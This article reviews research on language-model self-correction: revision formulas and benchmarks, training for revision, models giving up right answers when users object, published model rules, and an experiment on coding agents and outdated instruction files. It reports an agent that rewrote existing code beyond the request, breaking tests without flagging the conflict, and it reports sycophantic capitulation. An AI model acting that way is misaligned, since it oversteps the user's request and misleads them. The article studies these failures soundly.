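Let A be the share of answers that are right before the revision, k the chance that a right answer stays right, and f the chance that the model fixes a wrong one. The right answers afterwards are the ones that survived, Ak, plus the ones the model fixed, (1 − A)f. Accuracy after one revision is therefore

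Ak + (1 − A)f.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right (A = 0.90). When it revises, it keeps 97% of its right answers (k = 0.97) and fixes 20% of its wrong ones (f = 0.20). It therefore spoils 27 right answers and fixes 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 0.893. A user would do better to take the first answers, the do-nothing baseline. If only 600 of the first answers had been right, the same model would have spoiled 18 and fixed 80, and accuracy would have risen from 0.60 to 0.662.

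If the model keeps revising, accuracy settles at the level where it spoils as many answers as it fixes. Call this level L. Then L(1 − k) = (1 − L)f, which gives

L = f / (1 − k + f).

In the example, L is 0.20 / 0.23, or about 0.87. Each round of revision multiplies the gap between the model's accuracy and L by k − f, which is 0.77 here. A revision raises accuracy only if it starts below L.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same formula and test it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated A, k and f from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. When they raised or lowered the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, so repeated revision can erase the advantage of a good first answer.

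The theory treats k and f as constants, which is probably only roughly true, because a model will probably fix its easiest errors first and leave harder ones for later rounds. Yang and colleagues call L an upper bound, but accuracy will fall to L if the model starts above it. A developer can estimate L by marking only a few hundred answers before and after one revision.

### Self-review in 2023

Several early papers reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of these gains to the use of an answer key. The program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as they matched, so the model never had a chance to spoil a right answer. Without the key, accuracy fell. The table gives the percentage of right answers on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice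 questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA):

| Model | Test | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

After two revisions on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the problems. It changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, a difference of 1.2% of all problems. The totals imply that each kind of change affected at most about 13% of problems. On CommonSenseQA, the first revision lowered accuracy by 37.7 points, so GPT-3.5 must have abandoned at least half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often sound relevant, and that asking the model to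 review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

The wording of that request probably contributed. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one example, it correctly calculated that a month's supply of yogurt would cost $75, but after the request it said it had made a mistake and gave a wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo did better when asked only to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. Its score on 200 maths problems fell by just one problem, from 91.5% to 91.0%, but its CommonSenseQA score fell from 84.0% to 81.5%.

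A revision also takes three model calls, for the answer, the review and the new answer. Using three calls to get independent answers instead, then taking a vote among them, raised a slightly earlier GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train better revision into Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before training, revising its answers to competition-style maths problems lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. They compared their own method, SCoRe, with two kinds of supervised training. All the figures below are percentages of all problems:

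| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| The model's own successful repairs | 55.4 | 41.2 | 19.6 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
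| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

A model trained only on successful repairs changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right nearly eliminated this problem, but also halved the number of repairs. When such examples were added to the paired answers, the revisions stopped having any effect. Staruch and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained a grammar corrector on correct sentences.

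Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced a model that seldom changed its answer. On the training problems, repeating a correct first answer earns the same reward as correcting a wrong one, so training does not specifically reward learning to revise.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards a right second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the model would have written before this training, so that the model learns to treat the two attempts differently. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a progress bonus of α times the change in score from the first to the second. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is 2, the second answer's total reward is 3 for fixing an error, 1 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

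Under this reward, a model would earn more over both attempts by making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it (3) than by answering correctly twice (2). But the accuracy of the first answers rose to 60.0%, so the model does not seem to have learned to do this.

Most of the improvement in revision came from leaving right answers alone. Before training, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. In the formula, k rose from 0.70 to 0.98 and f from about 0.10 to 0.145. This would raise L from 24% to 86%, although Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision and warn that later ones may work less well.

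The pattern was different for code. On the programming test HumanEval, training Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe raised the share of problems that went from wrong to right from 7.9% to 15.2% and lowered the share that went from right to wrong from 4.9% to 3.0%.

### Gains reported in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found that revision can help without special training. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared many correction methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* and found that most raised average accuracy. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where repeated self-criticism raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%. On CommonSenseQA, the same method raised the average by only 1.1 points.

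The GPQA result calls for some caution. Its questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a baseline of 18.6% suggests that something was wrong with the first attempts. A weak first prompt can also make revision look better than it is. In one task that Huang and colleagues re-examined, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the original prompt did not make clear that all of them were required. With that prompt, revision raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

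Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report how many answers changed in each direction, which makes it possible to calculate the share of right answers each model abandoned and the share of wrong ones it fixed. Their tests include SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find values that make a formula true, a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBEH, and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam:

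| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3.5% | 25% |
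| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 27% | 16% |

Revision works best on SAT problems because a model can check a proposed solution by working through the formula, even if finding one is hard. Within BBEH, too, the gains were generally larger on tasks whose answers were easier to check.

Haiku's accuracy rose slightly on Humanity's Last Exam, but only because it had so few right answers to lose. It abandoned more than three-quarters of them. Gemini 3 Pro kept a far larger share of its right answers on BBEH's multiple-choice questions, but its gain there was small enough to be chance. Its rates give an L of about 88%, so the same rates would lower its accuracy on a test where it started at 90%.

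*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, found that revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models that did not use extended reasoning. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct. The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as the formula would predict if models start with more right answers on easy questions.

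Revision can also replace good work on tasks with no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Haiku changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues did not see this with the other models. They suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs changing.

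### Stronger models and errors they miss

A stronger model makes fewer errors, but they may be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three models to correct their wrong answers to school maths problems. DeepSeek, which had solved 94% of the problems, fixed 17% of its errors. GPT-3.5 had solved 66% and fixed 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku had solved 70% and fixed 29%. Li suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, whereas weak models more often make arithmetic mistakes.

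There is little evidence for this. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' results. In newer figures from Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro fixed the smallest share of its errors of any model on BBEH's open-ended questions, but the second-largest share on the multiple-choice ones.

Strong models have fewer errors to fix, so even if they fix the same share as weak models do, they can spoil fewer right answers before revision lowers their accuracy. At DeepSeek's accuracy and repair rate, revision raises accuracy only if the model keeps at least 98.9% of its right answers. For GPT-3.5, the threshold is 86.4%. Li tested only wrong answers, so the study does not show whether either model would reach its threshold.

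Over-abstention happens here too, when a model leaves its own mistakes in place. For *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the same error appeared either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, a model would correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but would end its turn if the same statement appeared as its own. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's).

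Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own replies than for the same errors in users' messages. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only about 28% of them in its own replies.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, and training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76%. The models evidently could correct many of the planted errors but did not. They had more trouble with natural mistakes, catching only 4% to 11% of the model-made errors that Tsui presented as a user's.

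These experiments started from wrong answers, so they measure only the benefit of reconsidering. Adding "Wait" after every answer would also prompt the model to reconsider correct ones. The successful repairs that Kumar and colleagues used for training had the same drawback, since they taught the model to change answers but not when to stop.

### What an outside check changes

If a perfect test tells the model which answers are wrong, it can leave the right ones alone. Then k = 1, and accuracy after t rounds is

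1 − (1 − f)^t (1 − A).

With A = 0.90 and f = 0.20, accuracy rises to 92% after one round and 96.7% after five, instead of falling towards 87%. When Yang and colleagues gave models a perfect checker, accuracy also climbed towards 100%.

The first version of the paper by Huang and colleagues shows how much a checker with the answer key can raise accuracy even when the revisions are random guesses. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. A program that started from GPT-4's answers, guessed at random among the remaining options, and stopped when the key marked an answer correct would reach 91.0% accuracy after two rounds. GPT-4's own revisions with the same key reached 85.5%.

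Nobody has an answer key in ordinary use, but unit tests can check code, and a calculator or search engine can check some claims. Tie and colleagues found that methods using outside resources gave steadier gains. One method, Reflexion, lowered average GSM8K accuracy by 19 points without tools and raised it by 3 with them. The error message from a failing test may also raise f by showing the model what to fix.

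Real tests are also sometimes wrong. A test that rejects right answers can lead the model to replace them with wrong ones, while a test that passes wrong answers only leaves them unfixed. Suppose a test rejects 5% of right answers and the model abandons half of those. If the model starts at 90% accuracy, it loses 2.25 points, more than the 2 points it would gain by fixing a fifth of its errors.

### When a user disputes a right answer

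A user's objection is also an outside check, though often an unreliable one. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they will dispute 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones. A disputed answer therefore has a 40% chance of being wrong, up from 10% before the objection, which is a good reason to check it but not to reverse it. *Who Flips?* (2026) makes the related point that "I think you're wrong" expresses disagreement as much as it offers evidence.

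Small models often abandon correct answers when a user objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that after a user pushed back, a Qwen model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and a Llama model in 43.1%. When their first answers were wrong, they switched to the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. At these rates, objections lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 25%. Qwen gave in more often to a simple "Are you sure?" than to an emotional appeal, while Llama did the reverse.

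Those rates include answers that the models would have changed anyway if someone had simply asked again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separate the two by replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection. They tested 11 leading models, mainly on 240 short moral scenarios in which the model had to say whether an action was wrong. The table gives the increase in changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of them:

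| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

These models would therefore rank very differently depending on which kind of objection a test used. Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdicts under either kind. The models changed their verdicts far more often on scenarios where their answers had varied between attempts. But even on scenarios where Sonnet 5 had given the same answer 21 times out of 21, it changed its verdict 17.5 points more often.

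Huang and Zhang do not treat either moral verdict as correct, so these figures measure how easily a model changes its verdict, not how often it abandons a right answer. They also used arithmetic problems, where the two can be told apart. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected its mistakes, while another gave up right answers without showing any new working. A single rate of changed answers would count both as giving way. Written working in the earlier answer could make a model hold on to a wrong answer as well as a right one.

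## Written rules on staying within the request

AI companies also publish general rules for how their models should treat any request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted by the German news site KIberblick in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

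### What the documents ask for

In the constitution, dated January 21, 2026, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If a student asks for help with an essay's grammar, a model might read the request too literally and correct a verb but ignore the misspelled name beside it. It might also read the request too liberally and rework the argument, as GPT-5 mini did with the essay on self-driving cars.

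Under the constitution, Claude should also point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, but it doesn't necessarily have to fix them. The wording leaves open when Claude may fix them without being asked.

OpenAI's rules were stricter a year ago. The October 27, 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* required the assistant and the user to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The assistant had to stay within that scope even if going beyond it "seems to be in the user's best interest". If a wider scope would give much better results, the assistant was supposed to tell the user and seek approval. OpenAI also warned against making the scope too narrow, because users asked to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything without looking.

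Under a separate section of that edition, the assistant should minimize side effects and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. The examples include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. None involves a needless line in a file the user wanted changed, but the general advice to tailor actions narrowly to the goal would cover that too.

In the edition's closest example to a bug fix, a user asks the assistant to fix a memory leak in an image-processing function, using a coding app that applies changes automatically. In the approved answer, the assistant reports that the function now frees a temporary image after use, and mentions no other change. The example doesn't include a second bug, so it doesn't show what the assistant should do if it finds one.

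OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which covers the current edition, stresses good judgment in situations that instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The principle on side effects, however, has moved from "root" level, which users cannot override, to "user" level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the move but cites Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

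In the new edition, OpenAI also says more about the difference between what people write and what they want. It criticises models that follow instructions only literally, but also any model that "privately decides" what a person really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to a consequence they had overlooked, and mention that consequence where appropriate. But it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. By the same reasoning, a model could mention a weak argument in an essay but not replace it.

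In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline that generally bars editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, provided that a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The guideline warns that a model can go beyond the request and change a sentence's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it. For example, if a source says that a drought "may have contributed" to a famine and the model shortens this to "contributed", the citation no longer supports the sentence. An editor who checks only the grammar would miss this, so the review has to include the sources.

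### A typo next to a security flaw

Suppose a user pastes this Python function and writes "fix the typo in this function":

```
def find_orders(db, customer):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + custmer + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The typo is "custmer", and the minimal edit adds one letter. The security flaw, called SQL injection, is in the same line. The function pastes whatever the customer typed into a database command, so someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as their name will receive every customer's orders. The usual fix is to put a placeholder in the command and pass the name to the database separately.

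The typo makes the function crash before it reaches the database, so nobody can exploit the flaw. Correcting it lets the function run and exposes the orders. An assistant that fixes the typo without mentioning the flaw does exactly what the user asked but leaves them worse off than they probably realise.

Under all the companies' wording, the natural response is to correct the typo, leave the rest of the line alone, and explain the flaw in the reply. The constitution asks Claude to point out other bugs. The 2025 Model Spec calls for the assistant to give notice and get approval before going beyond the agreed scope. The 2026 edition asks the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked. The assistant can also include the safer line in its reply, so the user can accept it in a few seconds.

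Another reason to wait for an answer is that the replacement might fail. Some database libraries use a question mark as the placeholder and others use `%s`, and the function doesn't show which library it uses.

Fixing the flaw without asking is appropriate when the request already covers it. The user may have written "fix the typo and anything unsafe", or the typo may itself be the flaw. If an access check blocks the role "gest" when it should block "guest", adding the missing letter fixes the flaw. If the user wrote "the typo" but "custmer" appears a second time in a comment, few people would object to the assistant correcting both, and asking first would be the sort of trivial confirmation that OpenAI warns about.

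An assistant can leave minor issues unmentioned. The same line uses `SELECT *` to fetch every column of the table, and many programmers would prefer to list the columns they need, but someone who asked about a typo doesn't need to hear about that. Not mentioning the injection vulnerability would make sense if the user had said that the function was a deliberately unsafe example for a security class.

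The documents leave several versions of the request to judgment:

- An agent may have permission to correct the typo and also to release the program. Adding the letter in an editor is easy to undo, but releasing the program would expose real orders. OpenAI's 2025 advice to seek confirmation before potentially costly actions suggests stopping before the release.
- The assistant may be running unattended, with nobody to approve a wider fix. It can still describe the flaw in its final report, though whether it should release the program in the meantime depends on how much harm a delay would do.
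- Another program may receive the reply and accept only code. A warning could then break that program, and a comment inside the function would be a small unrequested edit. This may still be the least bad option if no person will see anything else.
- The assistant may only suspect a flaw. Neither the constitution nor the 2025 Model Spec gives a probability at which a suspicion becomes worth mentioning.

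New examples could settle some of these questions, but Mowshowitz complains that many of those in the 2026 Model Spec have obvious answers and do not show a model what to do in difficult cases.

A project's own rules can make the decision harder. Suppose the instruction file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session includes the rule "Always use placeholders in SQL commands". The rule clearly applies to any new command the agent writes, but it is less clear whether the rule also permits the agent to rewrite an old one while correcting a typo.

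### Outdated instruction files

In an October 2026 experiment, some agents took rules like this as a reason to rewrite old code, even though the rules were out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tested agents on 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and a request for a new feature. Each project's instruction file asked for one set of conventions, while the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might ask for status messages with Python's `print` command when every module used Python's logging system. The requests described only what the feature should do.

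The researchers used two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice under the ordinary conditions and twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all their projects. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply.

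| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in new code that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

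Without the sentence, both agents nearly always followed the outdated file in their new code. Codex CLI also rewrote existing modules in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The researchers then restored and ran the original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the existing code stored the columns of a task board as a type called `Column`. The agent followed the file and replaced this type with plain text values, so the tests could no longer find `Column`.

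The 20 rewrites came from only 12 of the 40 projects. Codex CLI worked on each project twice, so it must have rewritten old code both times in eight of them and once in the other four. Whether it rewrote old code therefore depended heavily on the project, and a team whose project had this problem would probably see it repeatedly. The rate of 20 in 80 is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, particularly because the researchers built every project to contain a conflict.

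Claude Code noticed the conflict and rewrote nothing, but it did not always resolve the conflict sensibly. In one reply, it reported that four existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", its instruction file. It had read the working code, yet it treated the code as the problem. Even so, its reports gave users a chance to correct the file, while Codex CLI did not report the conflict. The agents differed in both model and software, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made Codex CLI more willing to rewrite old code.

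### Rules as cause and remedy

The researchers attribute the agents' behaviour to the way each source reaches the model. The software presents the instruction file as part of the user's message, and Claude Code adds an instruction to follow it exactly. The model sees the existing code later, as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that a malicious web page cannot take control of an agent. The same ranking favours an outdated description phrased as a command over the code that contradicts it.

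OpenAI's 2025 wording gives tool output no authority by default, but it says that users who ask for a new feature normally expect a coding assistant to follow AGENTS and README files. Codex CLI's rewrites seem to have breached two safeguards in that wording: the model should set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken, and if it goes ahead on a guess, it should state the assumption prominently in its answer. Nobody was available to answer questions during these runs, but the agent could still have mentioned the conflict at the end.

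The extra sentence worked without changing the project's file or the file's place in the model's input. Because the sentence was itself an instruction, the agent could now follow the code without disobeying its instructions. This fits the researchers' explanation, though they did not test it separately by, for instance, letting the agent find the outdated file with a tool. The sentence also combined a request to report conflicts with an order of precedence. The request to report conflicts cannot explain Claude Code's improvement, because Claude Code was already reporting nearly every conflict while following the file. For Codex CLI, having to look for inconsistencies may have helped as much as the order of precedence did.

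Earlier instructions to preserve code or to abstain from fixing it also reduced unnecessary edits, but this sentence is narrower. It specifies which source the agent should trust when two disagree, and it leaves the rest of the project's instructions in force. It also works before anyone has found the outdated line. That matters because, in a survey of 441 company repositories that the researchers cite, 73.8% of AI configuration files had never been changed since their creation, though some may still be accurate.

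Anthropic says that specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but that it prefers judgment in most cases because such rules can fail in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. The outdated line about `print` failed in this way. The sentence that corrected it is also a specific rule, and it can fail when the code is out of date instead.

Suppose a team decides to store prices as whole cents instead of decimal numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. It updates the instruction file first and plans to convert the old modules over the next month. An agent with the extra sentence would see that the file and the code disagree, follow the code, and write new modules with decimal prices. Its final reply should at least mention the conflict, so a careful reader could catch the mistake. The experiment didn't include this case, because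 the file was always the outdated source.

The researchers suggest that developers train models to tell rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and the existing code cannot make it false. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which an agent can check by opening a few files. The team converting its prices has written neither a standing rule nor a description of the current code. It could avoid the problem by stating in the file that new code stores whole cents, older modules still use decimals, and agents should leave those modules alone until someone asks to convert them.
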